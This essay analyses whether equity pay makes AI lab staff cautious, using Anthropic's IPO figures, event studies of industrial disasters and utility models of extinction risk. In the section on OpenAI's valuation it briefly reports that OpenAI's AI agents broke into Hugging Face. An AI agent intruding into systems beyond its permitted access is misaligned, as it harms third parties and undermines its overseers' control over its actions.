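# Whether equity stakes give AI lab staff reason to avoid catastrophe

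## What AI lab staff own and how it becomes money

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, pay their staff partly in salary and partly in claims on the company. Those claims have made many employees rich at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Leaders of both companies call the technology they work on dangerous. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its prospectus (the document a company must give investors before such a sale) listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the things that could go wrong (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

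Some people find it reassuring that AI lab staff own equity, because staff would then have a strong personal reason to prevent a disaster that would wipe out what they own. Whether this is right depends on what exactly they own, when they can sell it, how much of the harm would fall on them, and what they gain if a risky step goes well.

### Forms of equity

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. From here on, "equity stake" means the shares, or rights to shares, that an employee holds in their employer. Most staff start with rights and get the shares later.

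The simplest such right is the restricted stock unit, or RSU, which is the company's promise to give the employee one share once they have met certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. The employee pays nothing for the share, so they receive its full value before tax, whether it trades at $83 or $40 on the day it arrives.

An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Anthropic's staff hold about 1.8 billion options at an average strike of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). With the share price at $83, the holder of an option at that strike can buy a share for $2.91 and gain $80.09. If the share price fell below $2.91, the holder would not buy. Because the strike is so far below the market price, these older options behave almost exactly like shares, and a 10% rise in the share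 price increases the holder's gain by 10.4%. An option granted at a strike of $83 pays nothing unless the share price rises above that.

For years OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units instead of either of these. The units entitled the holder to a portion of future profits, up to a cap, but no shares. OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it reorganized in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. Anthropic has the same legal form.

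Employees' equity grants vest, meaning that they become theirs in installments, commonly over four years. Someone who quits early forfeits whatever has not vested. OpenAI used to make new hires wait six months before any of their stock began to vest. Quartz reported that OpenAI dropped the wait in a job market where researchers move often and can command immediate payouts.

Even vested shares are hard to turn into money while the company is private, because they don't trade on an exchange and the company usually restricts who may buy them. The main way to sell is through a tender offer, an organized sale in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors or to the company. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion. The other way to sell is through a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy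 the company's shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. A listing normally brings a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell, though Anthropic let its non-founder staff sell a portion of their shares on the first day.

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, was caught between these stages. In *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), Ho described holding about $700,000 in vested shares, a "huge proportion" of Ho's net worth, with no legal way to sell until OpenAI had listed and the lock-up had expired. Ho advised former colleagues to sell in any tender offer open to them because of ordinary business risks, namely cheap rival models, spending that might outrun revenue, and a share price that could plausibly halve. A large stake makes its owner attentive to everything that could lower the share price,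 and an AI catastrophe is only one of many possible causes.

Limited liability applies to every form of equity described here, so shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts or damages. If a company causes $50 billion of harm and collapses, an engineer with $10 million of its shares loses the $10 million but, as a shareholder, owes nothing more.

### How large the stakes are

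Most newspapers reported at Anthropic's listing that about 5,300 employees held $232 billion in equity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows the calculation. Anthropic counted 1.774 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.027 billion under RSUs in its final prospectus. Multiplying the total by the $83 offer price gives $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million per employee.

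The $43.9 million figure is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. It is calculated before tax and before the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise the options. The RSUs, which make up about $85 billion of the total, had not vested on the day of the listing, so a holder who resigned the next day would have forfeited them. The count also omits shares that staff already own outright, which understates their holdings, and may include options that belong to people who have since left, which would overstate them. It's hard to say which of these two errors is bigger.

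The distribution matters more than the average. Cameron reports that Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. That is roughly half the workforce, so the median employee holds somewhere near $10 million, less than a quarter of the average, which is pulled up by a minority with enormous holdings. Hill also counted 598 employees other than the founders with at least $100 million each (Fore, 2026, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*), so that group must hold some $60 billion or more. CNBC's count was lower, at least 400. Much depends on when a person joined. Staff hired in 2023 hold nine-figure stakes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*, and a rank-and-file engineer from that year may well own more than a department head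 who arrived in 2026.

The comparable figures for OpenAI staff came out when the company was still unlisted, and they measure the stock it grants in a year rather than the total employees have built up. Projections that OpenAI showed to investors put stock pay at $1.5 million per employee in 2025. With about 4,000 staff, that is around $6 billion, or about half of the company's revenue, according to Quartz. Staff costs were also high at OpenAI's British arm. Citing its accounts, Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, mostly on salaries and share awards.

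Any estimate of what a stake is worth goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Five days after the debut, they had fallen below the $83 offer price (Dina 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). A holding worth $10 million at the offer price was worth $13.4 million at the opening, $11.7 million at that day's close, and less than $10 million the following Tuesday.

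One example, called the launch example here, is enough for the arithmetic. In it, a company is worth $1 trillion, a round number a little below the $1.27 trillion to $1.5 trillion that reporters gave for Anthropic at its listing. An employee holds $10 million of its shares, about the Anthropic median. The company is deciding whether to launch a new model. The launch would add 10% to the company's value, which is $100 billion for all the owners together and $1 million for this employee, but it would also bring a probability q of disaster. An Anthropic holding of the same size swung by more than $1 million in its first week on the Nasdaq.

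### Three kinds of catastrophe

"Disaster" in the launch example could mean very different things, and the employee's financial interest changes with the meaning. Three cases need separate treatment.

In a contained disaster, the company survives. For example, its model might help someone shut down a city's hospitals for a week. People die, and the company pays damages, loses customers and works under a stricter regulator. If the share price falls by 30%, the employee in the launch example loses $3 million on paper. Staff who can wait to sell may get much of their loss back if the price recovers.

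A company-ending disaster destroys the firm but leaves most people alive. The shares become worthless, so the employee loses all $10 million and has to live with the loss, with a mortgage and perhaps a bill from exercising stock options still to pay. The hopeful argument about equity is about this case, though usually only implicitly, and is strongest here.

Human extinction would also make the shares worthless, but it would do the same to money in the bank, since nobody would be left to spend it. Employees have the strongest possible reason to avoid this outcome, the worst of the three, but that reason is their own lives and everyone else's, and it would be just as strong if they owned no shares.

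So a blanket statement such as "staff would lose everything in a catastrophe" is true in two of the three cases, but is informative about the effect of equity in only one of them.

### Who holds the stakes and who controls the risk

A stake can make the world safer only through what its owner can do. Suppose the engineer with $10 million of shares could cut the chance of a company-ending disaster by a hundredth of a percentage point by taking more care. In expectation, that would protect $1,000 of the engineer's own money. A colleague with the same stake who could cut the chance by a full percentage point would protect $100,000, and a founder with $20 billion who could do the same would protect $200 million. The stake sizes are real, but the other numbers are made up. Gains from a higher share price also scale with the stake, so a 10% rise would be worth $2 billion to that founder.

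Founders have the largest stakes and the most control. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* that Anthropic's seven founders hold about $19.9 billion each and have all pledged to give away 80% of it. If they keep the pledge, each will have around $4 billion left for private use. It's not obvious how the pledge affects their attitude to risk, because a founder may still badly want money meant for charity, perhaps more so if they have plans for it.

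The founders' control of Anthropic is separate from those billions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its listing, describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits, held by a company that the founders own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested", generally elects the majority of the board. Employees other than the founders get a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that they and the employees, who have a great deal of money at stake, can together overrule the trust.

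Hired executives, who rank below the founders, set launch dates and decide how much staff time and computing power go to testing, so a handful of them can considerably change the risk of catastrophe. Their equity stakes vary with when they joined and what they negotiated.

Safety evaluators, the staff who test a model for dangerous abilities before release, are the most relevant group here because their reports can delay or clear a launch. An evaluator may own no more equity than an engineer, but any shares evaluators hold in their employer gain value from the launches they are supposed to judge. How much they hold is unknown. Anthropic gave investors total counts of options and RSUs but did not break them down by worker or role.

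The thousands of ordinary engineers and researchers who build the systems could probably stop any launch if they refused together to work on it. But most of them have little individual influence on whether a disaster happens, so the $1,000 in the calculation above may be too high.

### The comparison with cash pay

People who work at AI companies have many reasons to avoid a catastrophe that are unrelated to shares. They want to live, they have children and reputations, some could face prosecution, and quite a few took the job because they were worried about AI. Evidence that staff with large stakes are very careful would therefore not settle whether the stakes make them careful. The test is whether the same person would act differently if paid in cash instead of shares.

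To isolate the effect of equity, the comparison has to be between the same person with and without company shares, with the same wealth today. People who accept most of their pay in an AI company's stock probably differ from people who don't. They may be more optimistic about the company or more tolerant of risk. Wealth has to be equal because an engineer who took options years ago at a strike price of $2.91 is far richer than one who took their cash value at the time, and being rich could itself change how someone feels about gambling. The comparison is therefore between two versions of the employee in the launch example, one with $10 million in company shares and the other with $10 million in short-term government debt. Both have the same job, beliefs and family.

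| Result of the launch | $10 million in company shares | $10 million in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Success | gains $1 million | no change |
| Contained disaster, shares fall 30% | loses $3 million | no change |
| Company-ending disaster | loses $10 million | no change |
| Human extinction | loses everything | loses everything |

Both versions of the employee would lose their job in a disaster that ended the company, so the table leaves out lost salary. The effect of the shares is the difference between the two columns. That difference is a reason for caution in the middle rows, a reason to launch in the top row, and zero in the bottom row. An employee who sells shares in a tender offer, or on the exchange once a lock-up ends, and banks the proceeds moves from the first column toward the second.

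## The argument that owners should favor caution

Someone who owns part of a company gets poorer when it fails, and causing a catastrophe is a good way for a company to fail. The case for expecting AI lab staff with equity to be careful rests on three premises:

1. A disaster would destroy much or all of the value of the company's shares.
2. Staff have a large part of their wealth in those shares.
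3. Staff can make a disaster more or less likely through the care they take and the launches they support.

If all three hold, staff make themselves richer on average by being careful, and nobody has to order them to do it.

The idea that ownership makes people careful dates back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith complained that company directors, who manage other people's money, would never watch over it as anxiously as business partners watch over their own. In a 1976 model by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, a manager who owns 5% of a firm bears only a twentieth of the cost of anything they waste, so they have less reason to avoid waste than a sole owner, who bears all of it. For this reason, many large American companies require their chief executive to hold shares worth several times their annual salary. Carelessness about safety can also waste a company's value, so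 share ownership seems to be a remedy for that too.

The AI version of the argument has no standard statement. Its parts come from different people, and the premise about share value comes from investment analysts. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that AI models going rogue were "a real investment risk". Rolfes expected the damage to reach investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. Staff own the same shares as the investors Rolfes was advising, so the damage should reach them too.

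Staff should worry more than outside investors do. A pension fund that spreads its money over hundreds of companies loses little when one collapses. Many AI lab employees have most of their wealth in the company that pays their salary, and they can't always sell their shares. They also know more than outsiders about what could go wrong.

Another strength of the argument is that equity gives staff a reason to be careful even when no one is supervising them. An engineer who notices a flaw in a safety filter owns shares that the flaw endangers, even if no manager or inspector will ever read the code. Colleagues who hold shares also have a reason to object when someone cuts corners. A regulator would struggle to create either incentive with a rule.

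The premise that staff can affect the risk is weaker for ordinary work than it looks. In the launch example, the employee's $10 million is 0.001% of a $1 trillion company. Suppose some tedious extra checking would reduce the chance of a company-ending disaster, but the employee would pay $5,000 to avoid it. Their shares make the checking worthwhile only if it cuts that chance by at least 0.05 percentage points, a reduction worth $500 million to all the owners together. So the employee could skip checks worth almost $500 million to the owners without acting against their own financial interest. This is the same problem Jensen and Meckling described, but with a stake of 0.001% instead of 5%.

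Launch decisions are different, because an executive doesn't have to work extra evenings to delay a launch. The executive's shares gain or lose in the same proportion as everyone else's, so an executive who thinks only about their own stake will weigh the launch as the owners would. How cautious that executive will be therefore depends on how much risk the owners would want to take.

### How much risk a shareholder accepts

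In the launch example, the employee's $10 million stake becomes $11 million if the launch goes well. If the launch causes a company-ending disaster, which happens with probability q, the stake becomes worthless. Someone who cares only about the average result, whom economists call risk-neutral, gains from the launch when

(1 − q) × $11 million > $10 million,

which means that q must be below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

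That 9.1% is the employee's risk threshold, the added probability of disaster above which they lose in expectation. The 10% gain is how much the shares rise if no disaster follows. When the added probability q is 5%, the launch raises the expected value of the stake by $450,000, and when q is 15%, the launch lowers it by $650,000.

The size of the stake doesn't affect the threshold. A founder with $20 billion of shares has the same 9.1% threshold as the employee with $10 million, since the founder's possible gain and loss are both 2,000 times larger. Giving staff more shares makes them care more about the decision, but it doesn't by itself make them want to take less risk.

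A threshold of 9.1% is also very high, since it means accepting a one in eleven chance that the company is destroyed. A company that took ten such gambles in a row would have only a 39% chance of surviving them all. Risk-neutral shareholders wouldn't mind, because if the company survived it would be worth about 2.6 times its starting value, which on average makes up for the risk of losing everything.

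Most people are not risk-neutral about their life savings. An employee with $2 million outside the company would find a fall from $12 million to $2 million much more painful than a rise to $13 million would be pleasant. Under a common model that treats every doubling of wealth as equally valuable, the employee's threshold drops from 9.1% to 4.3%. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the argument that owners should favor caution, especially for staff who own little besides their shares. If the same employee had $40 million elsewhere instead of $2 million, the threshold would be 8.2%.

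If the disaster is contained and the company survives, only the size of the loss changes in the calculation. If success would raise the share price by a fraction g and disaster would lower it by a fraction L, a risk-neutral employee would accept a chance of disaster up to g/(g + L). With a 10% gain and a 30% loss, that is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

### Reasons to test and reasons to launch

Suppose the company could spend $1 billion on further testing that would cut the chance of a company-ending disaster by one percentage point. The employee, with $10 million in shares, would bear $10,000 of the cost and save an expected $100,000 on those shares, so they have a financial reason to argue for the tests. Their double, who holds the $10 million in government debt instead, would gain and lose nothing, salary aside.

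The best thing about paying staff in shares is that it gives them a financial reason to want inexpensive safety work that protects the company.

The double, however, also gains nothing from a launch. At q = 5%, the employee with shares expects to be $450,000 richer if the company goes ahead. If both have the same private doubts about the model, the one with shares has an extra reason to set them aside. Above 9.1%, the shares become an extra reason for caution, but AI company staff presumably think very few of the launches their companies consider have anywhere near a 9% chance of destroying the company. Equity will therefore usually give a risk-neutral employee a reason to favor launching.

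Much safety work also takes time, which can cost the company money. Suppose a delay let rivals win some customers, so that a successful launch added 9% to the share price instead of 10%. If the risk of catastrophe without the delay were 5%, a risk-neutral shareholder would agree to wait only if the delay cut it to about 4.1% or less. An employee with no shares would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Rolfes's advice to investors in Lauricella's interview reflects the same tension, telling them to watch for disclosures about safety incidents and also for whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

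The hopeful argument therefore holds only if shareholders would lose a lot in a disaster compared with what they stand to gain from taking the risk. If a disaster ends the company, the loss is total by definition. For disasters that companies might survive, the size of the loss is an empirical question, and there are decades of evidence from other industries.

### What shareholders lost in industrial disasters

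Economists measure such losses with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved over a few days without the event, usually from the movement of the whole market, and attribute the rest of the actual movement to the event. *How does the stock market respond to chemical disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) applies this method to 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. Half of the explosions killed or seriously injured at least one person, and a quarter released toxic substances. On average, the company lost 1.3% of its market value over the two days after the explosion.

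Worse accidents cost shareholders more. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna found that each casualty was associated with a loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a loss of $1 billion. The figure per casualty reflects more than payments to victims, because an explosion that hurts more people will often also destroy more equipment and stop production for longer, and a statistical analysis cannot fully separate these effects. Still, investors respond to the severity of an accident, as the argument that owners should favor caution requires.

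Investors also seem to consider which company is at fault. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility*, summarizing earlier research, reports that share prices react more negatively at the companies most directly involved in an incident.

Two days may be too short to see the whole loss. *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* (Laguna, 2010), a column written during the BP oil spill, put the loss from similar accidents at roughly 12% after six months. Estimates over six months are less reliable because more unrelated events can affect a company's share price. But an undergraduate thesis, *Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters* (2018), also found lasting losses after 58 explosions at American chemical plants between 1990 and 2017. Competitors' shares fell too, on average, so shareholders can lose from an accident at another company's plant.

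Laguna asked in a column whether losses of this size give managers enough incentive to invest in safety. In the launch example, they would not. A 12% fall would cost the employee $1.2 million, only slightly more than the $1 million they would gain from a success. If such an accident were the worst possible outcome, a risk-neutral shareholder would accept up to a 45% chance of it.

The most famous disasters cost shareholders far more. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company's shares fell by about 28% in just over a week, a loss of around $1 billion. BP lost about 55% of its market value, or some $100 billion, in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010.

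Shareholders in two electric utilities came closer to losing their whole investment. Shares in Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) fell by more than 90% in the three months after the meltdowns at its Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. In November 2018, a power line owned by the Californian utility PG&E started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E's shares fell from about $48 to about $8 in just over two months, by which time the company was preparing to file for bankruptcy.

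The table shows how each of these falls would affect the employee's $10 million. The last column gives the highest probability of such a fall that a risk-neutral shareholder would accept for a 10% gain if all goes well.

| Disaster | Fall in share price | Loss on $10 million | Risk accepted for a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average petrochemical explosion, two days | 1.3% | $130,000 | 88% |
| Similar accidents, six months | 12% | $1.2 million | 45% |
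| Union Carbide, Bhopal | about 28% | $2.8 million | 26% |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon | about 55% | $5.5 million | 15% |
| PG&E, Camp Fire | over 80% | over $8 million | 11% |
| TEPCO, Fukushima | over 90% | over $9 million | 10% |
| Company-ending disaster | 100% | $10 million | 9.1% |

The last row is true by definition. The other falls were measured over very different periods, and the four named disasters are among the worst that any listed company has caused, so the figures are not estimates of what an AI company would typically lose. But they do show that a disaster can wipe out most of a company's value even if the company survives, which leaves shareholders in almost the same position as if it had failed.

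Some of the losses did not last. Union Carbide's shares rose above their old price within about a year because of a takeover fight. BP's shares had regained part of their loss by the end of 2010. TEPCO came under state control and PG&E went through bankruptcy, but neither company's shareholders lost everything. An employee who could wait to sell would have done better than the table suggests, especially at Union Carbide.

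Bhopal killed far more people than the other three disasters combined, but Union Carbide's shareholders lost the smallest fraction of their money. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989. PG&E operated under California law, which can make a utility pay for fires its equipment starts even when it has not been negligent. Shareholders lose what they expect the company to pay or to stop earning, which may be much less than the harm to people outside it.

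The evidence suggests that large, visible disasters cost owners a lot of money, but that ordinary fatal accidents cost them surprisingly little. We can't tell from it how many accidents managers have prevented because they owned shares, since event studies include only accidents that happened.

### OpenAI's valuation after the Hugging Face break-in

AI companies have not yet caused anything like Bhopal, but they have had serious incidents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, The Information (2026) reported that the hack had alarmed OpenAI's employees. If the premise about share value applies to contained incidents, OpenAI's valuation would be expected to fall after the hack.

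OpenAI's shares lost no value on paper after the break-in. Outside investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March. In August it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, and 财联社's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (2026) reported that the price again valued the company at $852 billion. Staff who sold got the same price per share as before the break-in.

The $852 billion buyback price is weak evidence that the incident did no damage. OpenAI was the only buyer, and as Vested Finance's *OpenAI's $7 billion tender reveals a bigger shift in private markets* points out, it chose to buy at that price with no new outside investor to test it. According to 财联社, OpenAI had been preparing the buyback since the March funding round, so it may well have settled on the price long before the break-in by its agents.

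Private trades offer another comparison, but a poor one. The trading platform Augment estimated that second-quarter trades in OpenAI shares implied a value of about $899 billion, and the August price was 5% lower. It would be a mistake to attribute the gap to Hugging Face, because Augment's figure is an estimate, while the company chose the August price, which exactly matched the March one.

The autumn funding round is more informative because other people's money was at stake. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut it to $1.25 trillion in October. Young (2026, *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback*) linked the cut to a general fall in AI shares. In November the company reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

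Even after the cut, the valuation was 47% higher than in March. Ignoring newly issued shares, an employee with $10 million of stock in March would have had about $14.7 million. Investors who had known about the break-in for more than three months were willing to pay that price. They might have paid more if it hadn't happened, though nobody can know. If the incident did lower OpenAI's value, other news more than made up for it.

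One possible reason is that the harm was too small to matter to a company of that size. Another is that the costs Rolfes described, such as lawsuits and new regulation, may take years to arrive. Some investors may also have seen the break-in partly as a sign of how capable the agents were. If so, a contained incident could even raise the value of the shares, which is the opposite of the hopeful argument's premise. I know of no evidence that investors reasoned this way, but the valuations don't rule it out.

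### Share prices after calls to slow down

Anthropic's shares, unlike OpenAI's, trade on an exchange, so thousands of buyers and sellers set their price. The price also moves a great deal for reasons unrelated to safety. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, reported that the shares fell more than 10% on their second day, during a wider sell-off in AI stocks. On November 24 they dropped by as much as 13%. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) gave no clear cause, while Dina pointed to falling technology shares and quoted an investor who thought the offer price had been too high.

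With swings this large, a single piece of safety news would have to move the price enormously for anyone to be sure of its effect. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna had to combine data from 64 explosions to estimate an average effect of 1.3%.

The clearest test so far came on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values, and to protect it better against theft. The delay could be longer if the work had not gone well enough by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

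정 (2026) reported in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, adding some $190 billion to the company's value. Shareholders who cared only about speed should have sold. A $10 million stake would have gained almost $1.6 million that day.

It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the delay. The shares had already gained roughly 11% the previous Friday and another 3% before trading began on Monday, as investors waited for the company to join several widely followed stock indexes (EconoTimes, *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*, 2026). Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's plans. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) listed favorable broker ratings and bargain hunting after the recent fall as reasons for the rise, alongside relief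 about Anthropic's approach to safety. The whole market also rose that day.

Even so, the delay didn't cause a collapse, and on December 3 the shares closed higher still, at $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). But a six-week delay is only a modest test of shareholders' patience. Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely (quoted in Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Stopping would threaten the revenue on which the share price depends, and nothing that happened on November 30 suggests investors would welcome it.

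An earlier episode gives some idea of how they might react to an industry-wide slowdown. On September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down in developing more capable models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly backed the idea. Chipmakers' shares fell when markets opened on Monday, September 14. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

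Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that companies that buy the chips did better, with morning gains of almost 2% for Alphabet, 1.6% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Meta. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that in a slowdown these companies could stop building data centers and collect the profits from existing ones. Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, since no lab had announced a halt to training. Oil prices and interest rates were rising on the same day, which makes the falls harder to interpret.

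Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in September. The nearest substitute was SoftBank, a Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Its shares fell 10%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). SoftBank owns much else, including a chip designer, so the fall is only a rough guide to what OpenAI's staff would have lost. But it suggests that employees who want their company to take six more weeks over safety may have little to fear for their shares, while those who want the whole industry to slow down may be arguing for something that would reduce their own wealth.

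## Extinction risk and rival companies

The 9.1% threshold in the launch example is based only on money. If the disaster is human extinction, the employee would also die, so the threshold is a poor guide to how much risk they would accept.

### What shares add to the fear of death

Economists analyze such choices by assigning each outcome a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the person concerned. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, and let death have a utility of zero.

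Suppose the disaster in the launch example is extinction. Without the launch, the employee's utility is u($10 million). With it, the employee survives with probability 1 − q and has $11 million, or dies with probability q, which adds nothing to the average. The employee therefore gains from the launch when

(1 − q) × u($11 million) > u($10 million).

The double, who holds $10 million in government debt, would still have $10 million after a successful launch. For the double the condition is

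(1 − q) × u($10 million) > u($10 million),

and no value of q above zero satisfies it.

Both versions of the employee have the same life and wealth to lose, but only the shareholder could profit from the launch. When the danger is extinction, the shares add a reason to launch and no reason for caution. The shareholder also has any other reasons the double may have for wanting the launch, such as the hope of new medicines.

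### Whether wealth makes people more careful

A defender of equity pay could answer that rich people have more to lose by dying, so employees made rich by their shares should especially fear extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, and his model can be used to test this argument.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones chose both numbers for illustration. Society decides how many years to run the AI, and the survivors then live at the resulting level of consumption forever. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

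v(c) < g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly extinction risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by Jones's estimate and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, society should start the AI and keep going until people are so rich that v has reached 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption is worth the same, consumption would have to grow 55-fold before v reached 10. That would take 40 years and bring a total extinction risk of about one in three. The parameter γ measures how sharply utility curves, and it is 1 in the logarithmic case. At γ = 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, so society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a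 4% risk. At γ = 3, the risk is 2%. If the AI's annual extinction risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be only 5 and society should never turn it on, whichever utility function is right.

In Jones's second model, society makes a single choice between staying with 2% growth and adopting AI, which carries an immediate, one-time risk of extinction. The first three rows of the table give the highest risk worth taking in that model. The last three apply Jones's utility functions to the launch example, assuming that the employee has no other wealth and spends 4% of the stake each year. That comes to $400,000, ten times the average American's consumption.

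| Gain if everyone survives | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society: 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Society: infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Society: 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Employee: $10 million of shares rise 10% | 1.1% | 0.13% | 0.013% |
| Employee: $10 million of shares rise tenfold | 22% | 1.3% | 0.08% |
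| Double: $10 million in cash, no change | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jones's model of society can plausibly be applied to one employee, because Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent, for each individual, to any other 10% chance of dying. The model leaves out how much the employee cares about their children or future generations. Including that concern would lower the employee's thresholds further.

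Wealthier people would accept less extinction risk for the same percentage gain in consumption. For a 10% rise, an average American would accept a risk of about 1.5% under any of the three utility functions. The employee with $10 million would accept less, and much less if γ is 2 or more. If γ is 2, a founder with $20 billion would refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction for the same gain. Jones likewise concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards.

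An employee with $10 million in cash is just as afraid of losing the life it pays for as one with $10 million in company shares. A company that wants wealth to make its staff careful could therefore pay them in cash. An employee who sells their shares and keeps the money still has the caution that comes with wealth, but no longer profits from a risky launch.

The table also suggests that the shares often have only a weak effect on the risk an employee would accept. At γ = 2 they raise the acceptable extinction risk from zero to 0.13%, and nobody can estimate the risk of a launch to a tenth of a percentage point. The result depends heavily on γ, and much of the economic literature uses values above 1. Jones finds logarithmic utility (γ = 1) unappealing because it implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. But additional money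 may lose its value more slowly when it is intended for charity than when it is spent on oneself, since the tenth billion spent on malaria might save nearly as many lives as the first. The Anthropic founders who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth could therefore be more tempted by a large gain than this calculation implies.

Longer lives are the big exception in Jones's results. If AI also halved the death rate, even a cautious society should accept a risk of more than one in four, because longer life directly compensates for the chance of dying now. Some people in the industry have such hopes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Someone with that hope might accept great risk, but would do so with or without shares,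 since the cures would help the double as well.

Some insiders think the actual risk is far higher than any of the employee's values in the γ = 2 column. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But his figure covers the whole industry, so some of that risk would remain if Anthropic stopped work.

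### Launching because others will

Suppose that several rivals are about to launch similar models, and let q now be the chance of extinction if every company goes ahead. If the employee's company alone holds back, it loses customers to the others. Its shares fall by 10%, leaving the employee with $9 million, and the risk of extinction falls by only a quarter. These figures are invented, but they show what competition does to the threshold. The employee gains from launching when

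(1 − q) × u($11 million) > (1 − 0.75q) × u($9 million).

At γ = 2 this holds for any q below about 1.2%, roughly nine times the 0.13% that the same employee would accept with no rivals. The lost customers account for a small part of the increase, since the threshold would be 0.29% if holding back still removed all the risk. Most of the increase occurs because the company reduces the risk so little by holding back.

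If we ignore the effect on salary, an otherwise identical employee with no shares to lose would still want the company to hold back. Competition therefore widens the gap between what the employee would want with shares and without them.

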